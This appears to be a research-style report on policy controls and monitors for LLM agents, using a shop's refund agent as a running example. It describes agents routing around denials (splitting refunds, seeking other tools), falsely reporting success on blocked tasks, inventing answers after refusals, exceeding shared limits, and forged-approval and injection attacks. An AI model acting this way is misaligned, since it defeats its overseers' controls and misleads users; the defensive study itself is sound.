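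General safety training didn't stop agents from using unnecessarily broad tools. The team tested two small models before and after training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B became much safer on a standard test of harmful requests, with its score falling from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's use of such tools fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense because an agent that exports a customer table to answer an ordinary question hasn't been given a harmful request to refuse.

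An instruction to prefer narrow tools helped, but less once those tools had started to fail. Training aimed at the problem worked better. It reduced the share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B used an unnecessary broad tool from 64.9% to 27.0%, but the three models that received this training still used one in 19% to 40% of tasks. If the shop never needs the full export, it can remove that tool.

### What agents do after a denial

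The errors in that study were connection failures, but an agent may respond similarly to a denial and look for another route. After the denied $700 refund, the shop's agent could ask a supervisor, as the shop wants. It could also issue two $350 refunds, each within the limit on single refunds, or tell the customer that the money is on its way. Cartagena and Teixeira saw early signs of such varied responses, though they didn't count cases. Some models stopped after a denial, others tried hard to reach the same data through different tools, and a few reported success on tasks that the control had blocked.

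*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents, with and without restrictions, on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Under the strictest policy, an agent had no administrator rights, could write only to certain folders and could reach only a fixed list of internet domains. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they discovered it when something failed.

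All 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under this policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21%. Small differences between agents are not reliable, because each task had only three runs. Some of the lost success comes from seven tasks that no agent could complete without breaking the policy.

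On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. More runs ran out of time (16.4%, up from 12.0%) or finished with a wrong solution (15.5%, up from 12.8%). The agents rarely gave up early.

The team ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy and read every transcript to find the source of the extra cost. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. Almost all of the increase came from workarounds the agent tried when the policy blocked its usual approach, such as building its software tools from source code or looking for substitute data. The success rate stayed about the same on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

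These workarounds would not appear in an observe log. Runs that hit the network limit recorded an average of 10.5 network denials each, because the agent kept trying. In observe mode, the first connection would have succeeded, and the log might contain a single entry. An observe log can also overstate how many actions enforce mode would block. Suppose an agent exports a customer file it isn't allowed to read, then emails three extracts from it to a stranger. Observe mode would record four violations, but enforce mode might need to block only the export, since the agent would then have nothing to email.

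Davidovich and colleagues found a way to predict which tasks agents would do worse on. Before running any agent, they replayed the benchmark's own solution to each task under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where that solution still worked, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 where it failed and the team had to write a new one, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The shop could run a similar check by replaying the steps of some correctly resolved tickets in a test system with enforcement switched on.

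An agent's response to a refusal also depends on the model, and newer models aren't always more likely to comply. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that refused when it couldn't support an answer. Three agents, built on two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, said they didn't know on 24.4% of unanswerable questions without the refusals and 83.7% with them. For the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the refusals raised the rate only from 1.4% to 3.2%, although an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%. An agent can ignore a search tool's refusal and make up an answer. If a control blocks a refund request before it reaches the payment service, the agent can't issue the refund, but it can still tell the customer that it did.

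### How often a control blocks something the task needs

A false denial is a block on an action that the task needed and the user would have allowed. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, provides an example. A retailer's policy required the agent to identify each customer at the start of the conversation by looking up their email address, or their name and zip code. The draft check blocked a set of tools until the agent had identified the customer, but that set included the two look-up tools, so the agent could never have started work. An automatic repair step removed the look-up tools from the blocked set. The same kind of mistake occurred in 4 of 53 draft checks for the retailer.

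Observe mode would also have exposed that mistake by logging a violation at the start of every conversation. It would have been less useful in the second example, where an airline customer confirmed a booking but the booking call failed because of a data-format error. When the agent retried, the check blocked the call because it treated the customer's confirmation as already used. The agent then transferred the customer to a human. In observe mode, the retry could have gone through, leaving one odd log entry and no sign that blocking the call would have led to a transfer.

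Even a low rate of false denials affects many tasks, because agents make many calls. Let $p$ be the probability that the control wrongly denies a needed call, and $n$ the number of such calls in a task. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false denial is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a control wrongly denies 1% of needed calls, and its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks at least one of 30 needed calls is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or about 26%. To keep that chance below 5%, the control could wrongly deny at most about one needed call in 600.

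Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode, Claude Code's model-based check, blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. At that rate, about 11% of 30-call tasks would have at least one harmless call blocked. This is close to the 9.7% of harmless runs that auto mode stopped in Sistla and colleagues' tests of Tether, although those tests used a different model and different tasks.

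Auto mode reaches this rate in two stages. A fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage reviews whatever the first flagged. With the first stage alone, about 93% of 30-call tasks would have at least one harmless action blocked. But adding the second stage also raised the share of harmful actions that auto mode missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces the change for everyone on several subscription plans who hasn't chosen a different default, so these error rates now affect many users.

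In practice, errors are rarely independent. If the shop's policy has the wrong price limit for espresso machines, the control will wrongly block many refunds for espresso machines and none for kettles. A 1% error rate still means an average of 0.3 false denials per 30-call task, but fewer than 26% of tasks will have any, and those that do will have several.

A false denial also needn't ruin the task. Auto mode gives the agent the reason for each denial and tells it to look for a safer way, and Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds one. After three denials in a row or 20 in total, auto mode asks the user to step in, or ends the run if no user is present. If an agent recovers from a false denial with probability $r$, the formula becomes

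$$1-(1-p(1-r))^n.$$

If the control wrongly denies 1% of calls and a task takes 30 calls, false denials would ruin about 3% of tasks for an agent that recovers from 90% of them, and about 21% for an agent that recovers from 20%. The shop can estimate the false-denial rate $p$ in observe mode by having someone review the would-be denials, but it can learn the recovery rate $r$ only by blocking calls.

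That review takes judgement, because a denial during a legitimate task can be correct. In *Mind the GAP*, 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests broke a rule, and DeepSeek accounted for most of these. In one DeepSeek run, the user asked only for the value of a single setting. The model looked it up and then requested the entire configuration, which included secrets. Blocking the second call would not have interfered with the user's request.

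### When blocking helps the agent succeed

Blocking made every agent in *Permission Denied* less successful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found the opposite on the airline tasks in τ²-Bench, the customer service benchmark that Palumbo and colleagues used to test FORGE. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbids. If the agent cancels a ticket that isn't eligible for cancellation, the tool reports success, but the benchmark marks the task as failed because the database is now wrong. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

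Reddy and colleagues wrote four short checks, called gates. Before a tool changes anything, the gates compare the request with the database and either allow it or reject it with a reason. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% when the team repeated the experiment with three times as many runs. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

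The improvement came mostly from tasks where a gate blocked something, on which success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change on the other tasks was within chance. In one task, the user lies about a booking to get it cancelled. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. A better prompt might not help there, because the agent has the rule but has wrong information about the booking.

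Whether blocking raises or lowers success depends on what would have happened otherwise. Let $b$ be the share of runs in which the control stops an action that would have made the task fail, and $r$ the share of those that the agent then completes. Let $c$ be the share of runs that would have succeeded but in which the control stops an action, and $f$ the share of those that then fail. The change in the success rate is

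$$\Delta = br - cf.$$

On the airline tasks, an agent that breaks the policy usually fails the task, so $b$ is large and a correct block rarely turns a pass into a failure. Terminal-Bench checks only whether the work is done, so an agent that downloads a program from a forbidden site can still pass. There, $b$ is close to zero and blocking can do little except lower the score. The shop's figures would likewise depend on what it counts as resolved. If it counts a ticket with a $700 refund, enforcement will seem to make the agent worse.

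The first term also disappears when the tools already enforce the rules. τ²-Bench's retail tools reject many forbidden requests themselves, and success there fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates, a drop within the range of chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected requests. In FORGE, enforcement raised success by 6.8 points for the airline but only 1.1 for the retailer, which fits this pattern.

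Reddy and colleagues also checked how often each gate was right. The one that judges cancellations made 161 blocks, all correct, and produced nearly all of the improvement. The one that checks baggage made 42 blocks, and 40 of them were wrong. Both are ordinary code that gives the same answer for the same input, but that consistency did not make the baggage gate accurate.

Gates may help less elsewhere. The team tested them on the same tasks it wrote them for, and the explanation given with each rejection may have helped as much as the block did. GPT-4o mini is also an old and weak model. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team didn't repeat that experiment. Some agents never recovered after being blocked. In one task, GPT-4o mini hit the same gate repeatedly and failed all five attempts.

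*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that agents usually failed to recover after a rejected action. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and retail tasks from the earlier τ-bench. The same model planned each action, proposed it and judged whether to allow it. In runs with at least one rejection, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of the simpler tasks, and success on complex retail tasks was close to zero. With the extra planning and checking, runs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

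The two studies used models of different sizes and also checked actions differently. Reddy and colleagues' gates looked up the facts in the database, whereas Sah and colleagues relied on a small model's opinion, which may often have been wrong. Sah and colleagues' set-up also let an action through after three rejections in a row, so it did not fully enforce its rejections. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates the certainty of their finding as very low because nobody has replicated it independently.

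### Switching over

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, includes a gateway with both recording and blocking modes. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the full release to March 3, 2026. A security team can change the gateway's rules without changing the agent's code.

Each policy can be set to active or log-only, and so can the policy engine as a whole. If the engine is in log-only mode, the gateway blocks nothing, even if every policy is active. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* advises customers to test in log-only mode first, to avoid "unintended denials". The shop could start with the whole engine in log-only mode, then enforce one policy at a time. It can also return a troublesome policy to log-only mode without deleting it.

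For each log-only policy, the gateway counts the requests it would have decided differently if it had enforced the policy. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, a sustained count of zero means that activating the policy won't block current traffic. This holds only while the traffic stays the same, and a new model or a holiday sale could change it. A count above zero gives the number of affected requests, but not how many tickets will go wrong.

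The gateway tests each log-only policy against the active ones but not against other log-only ones. Suppose the shop's active policy permits refunds of up to $500, and the shop is testing two log-only rules. One permits refunds of up to $1,000 for loyal customers, and the other forbids all refunds above $500. The second rule gets a count of zero because the gateway already denies those refunds. If the shop activates both, the second rule blocks every refund above $500 that the first would permit. The shop would find the conflict if it activated one rule at a time and checked the counts in between.

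A rule that depends on a running total can start blocking as soon as an administrator enables it. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway where this can happen because usage limits count all usage since the start of the current period. If the shop introduced a daily refund limit of $5,000 on an afternoon when the agent had already paid out $6,000, the limit would block the next refund. The gateway's operators first try new controls in a log-only mode or with a small group.

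Enforcement also adds a delay, because each call has to wait for a decision. In Shaw's tests of Oathpost on a laptop, the median decision time ranged from 39.5 milliseconds for the wrapper in the agent's code to 91.8 milliseconds for the MCP gateway. That is short compared with the time a model takes to write a tool call. Oathpost reads the mode from the policy and ignores any mode the caller claims, so an agent can't put itself back into observe mode.

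Older security systems also have a recording mode. SELinux, the Linux access control system, has a permissive mode that logs each violation but lets the program continue. An administrator can apply it to the whole machine or to one type of program, much like AWS's two switches. Websites can use a content security policy to restrict where a page may load scripts and other content from. If the policy is report-only, the browser loads the forbidden content anyway and sends the site's owner a report. A site can enforce one policy and test a stricter one at the same time.

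The logs from these systems have some of the same limits. In permissive mode, a program may go on to commit violations that it would never have reached if SELinux had blocked the first one. But an ordinary program usually responds to a denial the way its programmer wrote it to, so an administrator can test it once and expect the same response next time, while an agent may try something different on each ticket. After the observe period, the shop would do well to enforce the policy on a small share of tickets and have someone read what the agent did after each denial.

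## What do tests on configured multi-agent pipelines show?

The shop has so far used one agent to read tickets, issue refunds and send email. It could instead give each task to a separate agent. The ticket agent, which reads text from strangers, would then no longer need the refund tool. However, the refund agent would act on messages from the ticket agent, and a limit on total refunds might have to apply across several agents.

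Several teams have tested controls on configured multi-agent pipelines, where the team that built the control also set up the agents' roles, the tools, the policy and the test tasks.

### Passing on authority

When one agent delegates work to another, it also hands over some authority. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes that this authority should never grow along the way. An agent's scope lists the resources it may use, the types of action it may take and the classes of data it may handle, as well as the combinations of actions it must not carry out. Write $P$ for any one of the three permitted lists and $F$ for the forbidden combinations. When one agent delegates to another, the receiving agent gets a scope that combines the giver's with that of its own role:

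$$P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{giver}} \cap P_{\text{role}}, \qquad F_{\text{new}} = F_{\text{giver}} \cup F_{\text{role}}.$$

The receiving agent can do only what both scopes allow, and it inherits every prohibition. Software outside the models computes these permissions, so an agent misled by an attacker can't grant authority it doesn't have.

Under this rule, if the ticket agent delegates refunds to the refund agent, the ticket agent needs refund authority itself, which the shop wanted to avoid. The shop would instead have to put both agents under a dispatcher that holds both kinds of authority and never reads a ticket. The dispatcher could be ordinary code.

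One agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and another to email outsiders, and together they can leak the file without either breaking a rule. Muruaga's control keeps a history of the session and blocks an action that would complete a forbidden combination. In tests on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, a program inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether a model followed the injected instructions. The control reduced the success rate of data theft to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the type of task. It also lowered the agents' task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

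The guarantee holds only if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the control handles requests one at a time. If the control checked two simultaneous requests against the same history, it could allow both halves of a forbidden pair. The rules also cover only types of action, not each call's arguments. The shop couldn't forbid reading an order history and then sending an email, because its agents do this for many tickets.

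Approvals can also change as agents pass them on. Suppose a supervisor approves a $700 refund for an espresso machine, and the ticket agent tells the refund agent that "the supervisor has approved the refund". The message omits the amount and the order number. Zhou and Zhang warn that a summary can also mix an approval with ordinary facts, so that the next agent can't tell who approved what. They suggest linking each claim in a summary to the original evidence and recording what its source is allowed to decide. The shop could store the approval as a record with the order and the amount, and have the refund tool check that record instead of the agent's message.

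### One item, two buyers

In Zhou and Zhang's purchase scenario, the user wants one item in total, but agents A and B are each allowed to buy one. Each agent's check passes because that agent has bought nothing yet, so the user ends up with two.

In general, if agent $i$ has its own limit $l_i$, separate checks guarantee only that the total is at most $\sum_i l_i$. The shared limit $L$ is safe if

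$$\sum_i l_i \le L.$$

A shop could split a $500 refund allowance between two agents, with $300 for one and $200 for the other. But it can't split one item between two buyers, so A and B need a shared count.

If they read the count first and update it later, both might still buy the item. The software therefore has to check the count and reduce it in one indivisible step, called an atomic reservation:

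1. A asks to reserve one item. The software finds one remaining, reduces the count to zero and agrees.
2. B asks to reserve one item. The software finds none remaining and refuses.
3. A buys the item. If the purchase definitely fails, the software restores the count to one, and B can try.

If nobody knows whether A's purchase went through, the count has to stay at zero. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) applies this rule to budgets in general, counting a reservation against the budget until its outcome is known.

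Reserving budget in advance can delay calls that the budget could have covered. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 incidents in which agents overran a budget, includes a test with three agents sharing 60 units. Each agent has to reserve 31 units before calling a model. Two reservations would total 62, so the second agent can't start until the first returns its unused units. In one version of the test, the three calls used only 69 units, or about 23 each, so two could have run at once within the budget.

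Splitting the budget in advance avoids the shared count but also needs careful implementation. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, deducts a child agent's allowance from its parent's budget when the parent hands it work. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent could increase its own budget by assigning one to a child.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested whether agents could instead keep to a shared limit by watching it. The test used a task from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of agents. A planner, an executor and a verifier, all running on GPT-6 Sol, shared a limit of 20 commands. Heng ran each version of the test five times.

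Without enforcement, the teams ran 57 to 72 commands and broke the 20-command limit every time. When the agents could see the live count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. When the software refused any command past the 20th, every team ran exactly 20 and had up to 32 further attempts refused. The teams' average progress on the task didn't fall. A fixed split of 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier also prevented every violation.

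### Five agents and a drug database

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE, their monitor for rules about earlier events, on MALADE, a multi-agent system that answers questions about whether a class of drugs affects a health outcome. One agent picks representative drugs and a second checks the selection. A third asks about each drug's effects, and a fourth, FDAHandler, answers by looking up the drug's label in OpenFDA, a public US government database. A fifth combines the findings.

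The policy allows only FDAHandler to look up labels, and only on behalf of a user with the right role. FDAHandler must first call a registration tool to get a supervisor's approval. The approval lasts one session, and a new session begins whenever the third agent hands over work. FORGE can enforce this because it records which messages and approvals came before each query, even when they came from different agents.

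In a test with no attacker, GPT-4.1 agents worked on three questions five times each, with and without FORGE. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved database queries, with at least one in every run. With FORGE, they again attempted 40 unapproved queries. FORGE blocked each one, and FDAHandler then registered the query and repeated it. The agents didn't seem to learn from earlier denials, since new sessions kept producing blocked queries.

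All 30 runs reached the correct answer. With FORGE, the mean time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the mean cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. Palumbo and colleagues report a slowdown of about 20%, but the increase in mean time is 13%.

The supervisor in this test was a tool, and FORGE's denial message included an instruction to keep calling the supervisor until it approved, which it eventually did in every run. The test therefore shows that FORGE can make agents complete the steps in the right order, but not what happens when a supervisor has a good reason to refuse.

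### A forged approval

An attacker might forge an approval instead of skipping it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a pipeline with four roles. An ordinary-code supervisor passes each task along, a researcher retrieves documents, a validator reviews the task, and an executor acts on a test database of 1,000 Enron email headers. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe requests.

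Before it acts, the executor requires an unused token that belongs to this task and has a valid signature. It also checks the requested action against a policy, regardless of the validator's decision.

In the first attack, the team replaced the validator with a program that approved every task and had the secret key for signing tokens. All the unsafe actions reached the database without the checks, and none did with both checks on. The team then tried each check alone in a single round of the 60 tasks. The policy check stopped every unsafe action, while the token check stopped none. The token check's failure is unsurprising, since a valid signature proves only that someone with the key issued the approval. The token check should stop an attacker who lacks the key, but the team didn't test that.

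The policy check's perfect score also means less than it seems to, because the main policy copied the labels used to grade the tasks. The team therefore wrote a second policy without using the labels, listing which resources each type of action may access. It agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks and also let no unsafe action through. But the same group wrote the tasks, the labels and both policies, so this agreement is weak evidence that the policy would suit anyone else's work.

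In the second attack, the researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, so the executor's checks had nothing to stop. But the forged text still disrupted the pipeline by making the validator more likely to reject legitimate tasks. It rejected 59% of them when the executor's checks were off and 49% when they were on. That difference must be due to chance, because the checks run after the validator has decided.

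To reduce these rejections, the team added an observer that used the same model to remove claims of prior approval before the validator read them. The share of legitimate tasks blocked fell from 49% to 7.4%. The validator now approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the executor's checks stopped those. The forged approvals were easy to spot, and Safin and colleagues caution that subtler ones might get past the observer more often.

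### Data that passes through several agents

A control can detect some violations only if it tracks data from one agent to the next. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, give an example from online shopping. An order agent sends a European customer's personal data to a shipping agent, which is allowed. The shipping agent then forwards the data to an analytics agent in the United States. A check at this second step doesn't flag the transfer, because it has no information that the data came from Europe. Their system, GAAT, attaches the data's origin and route to each record, so a rule can forbid the transfer.

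A test of GAAT used five order-processing agents, one of them deliberately misconfigured, and a policy with 25 rules. Each of the ten runs had 25 violations inserted among 500 operations. The violations involved missing consent, biased outcomes, data leaving its permitted region and unauthorized access.

GAAT prevented 98.3% of the violations and wrongly acted on 0.9% of legitimate operations. A central gateway prevented 89.4%. Checks around each agent, in the style of Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, prevented 78.8%, and AWS's policy language Cedar prevented 76.8%. A monitoring dashboard scored 27.1%, which is odd because it has no automatic enforcement.

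The ten runs contained 250 violations, so GAAT missed about four and the gateway about 26. The comparison also favored GAAT, because Pathak and Jain didn't give the other controls the data about origin and route, and ran NeMo with its default settings. They argue that controls that check one agent at a time can't find these violations, even with better tuning. That is true of the shipping example, but a Cedar rule could also block the transfer if the application supplied the data's origin. The test is therefore better evidence of the value of that information than of which product evaluates rules best.

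It is also unclear how many violations GAAT stopped in time. Pathak and Jain count a violation as prevented if GAAT blocked the operation before it finished. But they measure GAAT's response time from the end of the operation's trace record, and the median was 127 milliseconds. If the record covers the whole operation, the data would have reached the United States before GAAT responded.

They also report a 99.7% prevention rate on 12,000 recorded traces without inserted violations, and call this the more representative figure. The remaining 0.3% is the share of all traces with violations that were not prevented, about 37 in total. A prevention rate should instead be calculated from the number of violations. If 5% of the traces had contained a violation, for example, missing 37 out of 600 would mean a rate of about 94%.

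### Who set up each test

| | FORGE drug-safety case | Token-gated executor | GAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | MALADE's developers, four of whom also developed FORGE | The study's team | The study's team |
| Tools | Real public database, through an existing system | Sandboxed database that the team built from real email headers | The team's prototype, with artificial operations in the main test |
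| Policy | FORGE's team | The study's team, both versions | The study's team |
| Attacks or faults | None; the agents skipped approval by themselves | Chosen by the team: a compromised validator and a forged approval | Chosen by the team: four types of violation and one misconfigured agent |
| Tasks | Three questions with known answers, chosen by FORGE's team | 60 tasks that the team wrote and labeled | 500 operations per run, with violations at a rate the team set |

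FORGE's case is the closest to a real application, because MALADE already existed and the database was real. Even so, its developers included people who knew exactly how FORGE works.

### The case for configured tests

These tests are useful because the researchers controlled everything, so they could know how many violations there were. That total is needed to calculate how many a control misses. Safin and colleagues knew which 24 tasks were unsafe, whereas the shop has only its logs and complaints, and neither would reveal a wrong refund that nobody noticed.

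Holding the set-up constant also makes it easier to find what caused a change. *MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment from Cisco in which tools give fixed answers. The software stores each model response and reuses it when the model receives the same input again, so any difference between two runs must come from the control being tested.

They used this to add a spending cap, a content filter and other controls to a trip planner with four agents. On six ordinary queries, the controls never intervened and the agents took the same steps as before. On a query about a forbidden destination, the filter blocked one agent's database call before it ran, while the other three agents carried on unchanged. The checks took 0.12% of the total time on ordinary queries. Such a small effect would be hard to measure in a live comparison because the model's responses would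 vary too much.

A configured test can also trigger failures that would be rare or harmful in a live system. Zhou and Zhang point out that a successful run may never use an excessive permission or produce two requests at once. They want benchmarks to inject such conditions and to judge the recorded effects by rules written independently of the agent's plan.

In a similar test, Heng used simulated phone support in τ²-Bench and secretly undid changes after an agent had made them. Agents with ordinary checks on each tool call treated the job as done and scored an average of 0.07 out of 1. When software watched for the undone change and notified the agent, the agent repaired it in all 15 runs.

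### What the set-up leaves out

Tests on configured pipelines can show that a mechanism works when its assumptions hold, and how much overhead it adds in that set-up. Because researchers choose how often to inject failures, the tests can't show how often those failures happen elsewhere. For example, Pathak and Jain set the violation rate in their GAAT tests at 5% of operations.

If a policy check is ordinary code, it gives the same answer to the same request every time, so repeating a test a hundred times may add little evidence beyond the first run. Testing a wider range of requests would be more informative. Safin and colleagues' tasks covered 13 types of action, and the FORGE case concerned access to one database. The shop's customers will ask for things nobody considered when writing the policy, such as a refund on an order paid partly with a gift card.

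The tests also can't show that other developers will install a control correctly. Augé and colleagues assumed that their controls were correct and tested only how they worked in combination with the agents. The tests of GAAT's competitors are closer to an outside installation, because Pathak and Jain set up other organizations' products without consulting the products' developers. They acknowledge that the products might do better if experienced users set them up. Outside developers might likewise get less than 98.3% from GAAT.

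Even a control's author can make it count the wrong thing. In Heng's first attempt at the TeamBench experiment, the control made no difference to how many runs passed. It counted entries in an internal ledger, which the task already limited, instead of the shell commands, of which the teams ran 22 to 67 against a limit of 20. Heng found the mismatch by auditing the runs after scoring them, then corrected the control and repeated the experiment. A shop that made the same mistake would see a control running without errors and might have no reason to check.

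## What changes when the application belongs to someone else?

In a configured pipeline, the people who wrote the control also decide where its checks go, who holds the keys and which requests count as violations. When the shop installs the same control, the shop's developer makes those decisions, and the mail and payment companies make some of them too.

The developer has to wrap each tool. If a colleague later adds a gift-card tool and forgets the wrapper, the control won't cover that tool, but it will keep running and its log will look normal. The developer also chooses where to store the payment key. A gateway can enforce the refund ceiling only if the agent can't reach another copy of that key, and a shop may well have a copy in an old accounting script on the same server.

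Some of the good results with FORGE and with Reddy and colleagues' gates may have depended on error handling. In both cases, the agent received the reason for each denial and could correct itself. If the shop's code catches every error and returns "request failed", the agent may mistake the denial for a network fault and try again.

The payment company updates its service on its own schedule, so the control's description of a tool can become wrong even if nobody at the shop changes anything. The shop also hasn't written down the right answer for every ticket. If the control correctly follows the written rule and blocks a $520 refund for a regular customer, the manager might still think the refund should have been approved.

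### "Send this summary to Alice"

A restriction may also fail to reach a service that somebody else runs. In Zhou and Zhang's email example, the policy allows only sending a summary to Alice, but the token permits sending mail to anyone, so the mail service would also deliver to Bob. The token doesn't contain Alice's name, so the service can't use it to enforce the restriction. Either the service has to receive the restriction and check the request against it, or something has to check the recipient before the request leaves the shop.

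Zhou and Zhang's condition was that $E$, the effects that the credentials and checks let through, must stay within $P$, the effects that the policy permits. An outside service describes its operations in its own terms, so the full version uses a mapping $\alpha$ to translate them into the terms of the policy:

$$\alpha(E) \subseteq P.$$

For Ana's ticket, $P$ contains emails to Ana and refunds of up to $500 on her order. The shop's credentials allow far more, so a check at the gateway has to block anything outside $P$.

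| The policy | What the credential allows | What the gateway has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Email only Ana | Email to anyone | The recipient with Ana's record |
| Refund only Ana's order | Refunds on any order | The order number with the ticket |
| Refund at most $500 | Refunds of any amount | The amount with the ceiling |

If every request passes through the gateway and all three comparisons are correct, the condition holds. But if the agent can also reach the key in the accounting script, $E$ again includes a $5,000 refund to a stranger, even though the gateway works correctly. $E$ consists of what the controls would allow, whether or not the agent has tried it, so a month of clean logs can't show that the condition holds.

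The mapping $\alpha$ can also be wrong. Suppose the shop starts selling in Europe and the gateway compares only the number in the refund request with 500. If a euro is worth $1.10, a refund of €480 passes the check but costs the shop $528.

### Narrower scopes

The most direct remedy is a credential with the restriction built in, but the service's owner has to offer one. Most large web services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize an application without giving it a password. The user approves the request on the service's own site, and the application receives an access token. The token has one or more scopes, which are named bundles of rights such as reading calendar events or sending mail.

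*Beyond OAuth* (2026) objects that a scope covers a type of operation but not the values in it. For example, the same scope permits an email to Alice and an email to Bob. The paper's alternative, PAuth, ties each authorization to the particular operation and values that the user's task implies. It allowed every harmless task and blocked every adversarial call on AgentDojo and on a separate OpenClaw deployment. However, AgentDojo is now an easy benchmark, and a perfect score on the paper's own test suites is weak evidence that PAuth would do as well on other people's tasks.

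OAuth extensions can also carry finer details. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out that these extensions help only when the authorization service has been given the agent's assignment and every service behind it honors the result, and the shop can't make the mail company meet either condition.

MCP has its own authorization rules, which build on OAuth. Under the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a support agent's session with an MCP server for the shop's orders could go like this:

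1. The agent's software contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it needs, such as `orders:read`.
2. The user approves that scope, and the software receives a token for this server.
3. The agent later requests a refund. The server refuses again and names `refunds:write`.
4. The software asks the user to approve a new token that includes both scopes.

The last step is called step-up authorization. If $S_{\text{old}}$ is the set of scopes the software has already requested and $S_{\text{needed}}$ the set named in the refusal, it should request

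$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} \cup S_{\text{needed}}.$$

Here the software adds new permissions to the ones an agent already has, whereas Muruaga's delegation rule takes an intersection, so authority can only shrink as agents pass it on. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP, explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time and need more privileges as new information turns up. Keeping earlier permissions spares users from approving the same scope repeatedly, but an agent that needed to issue one refund in the morning may still be able to issue refunds in the afternoon, unless the shop starts a fresh session for each ticket.

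The first request can also be too broad. If the server doesn't name a scope, the software should ask for every scope the server lists as supported. Under the rules, that list is meant to contain only the scopes that basic use requires, but a server's owner could list every scope.

The strictest rules limit each token to one server. The software must state which server a token is for, and each server must reject tokens issued for any other. A malicious server therefore can't reuse the token it receives to access the shop's order server. If an MCP server calls the payment company, it needs a separate credential, and the refund ceiling can be lost at that step, just like Alice's name.

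Authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules apply only to servers that the agent reaches over HTTP. A server that runs on the same computer and exchanges messages locally should take its credentials from its environment, such as a setting on the machine. In that case, the shop has to work out for itself what the key allows.

These rules could have protected Alice's summary if the mail server had required a different scope for each recipient. They allow the scopes needed for a call to depend on the call's arguments, but they don't require this, and the server's owner would have to create and check those scopes.

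Even a server that follows the rules depends on the client software. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reported that when a tool needed a scope they hadn't yet granted, Cursor showed the error but offered no way to approve the scope. The user had to log out completely and start again. This is a single bug report about one version, but a developer who often ran into the problem might be tempted to request every scope at the start.

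### Choosing among the scopes on offer

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that for every method in 517 APIs, Google publishes a list of scopes that authorize it. Any one scope on the list is enough, and when there are several, Google leaves the choice to the developer.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice. It reads a service's public documentation and records which methods each scope allows. It then places one scope below another in a hierarchy if the higher scope allows everything the lower one does. Scope names are a poor guide to this order. In Microsoft's Outlook, for example, the hierarchy doesn't place `Mail.Read` below `Mail.ReadWrite`, though the names suggest it would.

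The agent then submits a plan, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers it. Write $x_v = 1$ if the solver selects scope $v$ and $x_v = 0$ if it doesn't, and let $c_v$ be the number of methods that $v$ allows. If $V_i$ is the set of scopes that authorize call $i$, the solver minimizes

$$\sum_v c_v x_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v \in V_i} x_v \ge 1 \text{ for every call } i.$$

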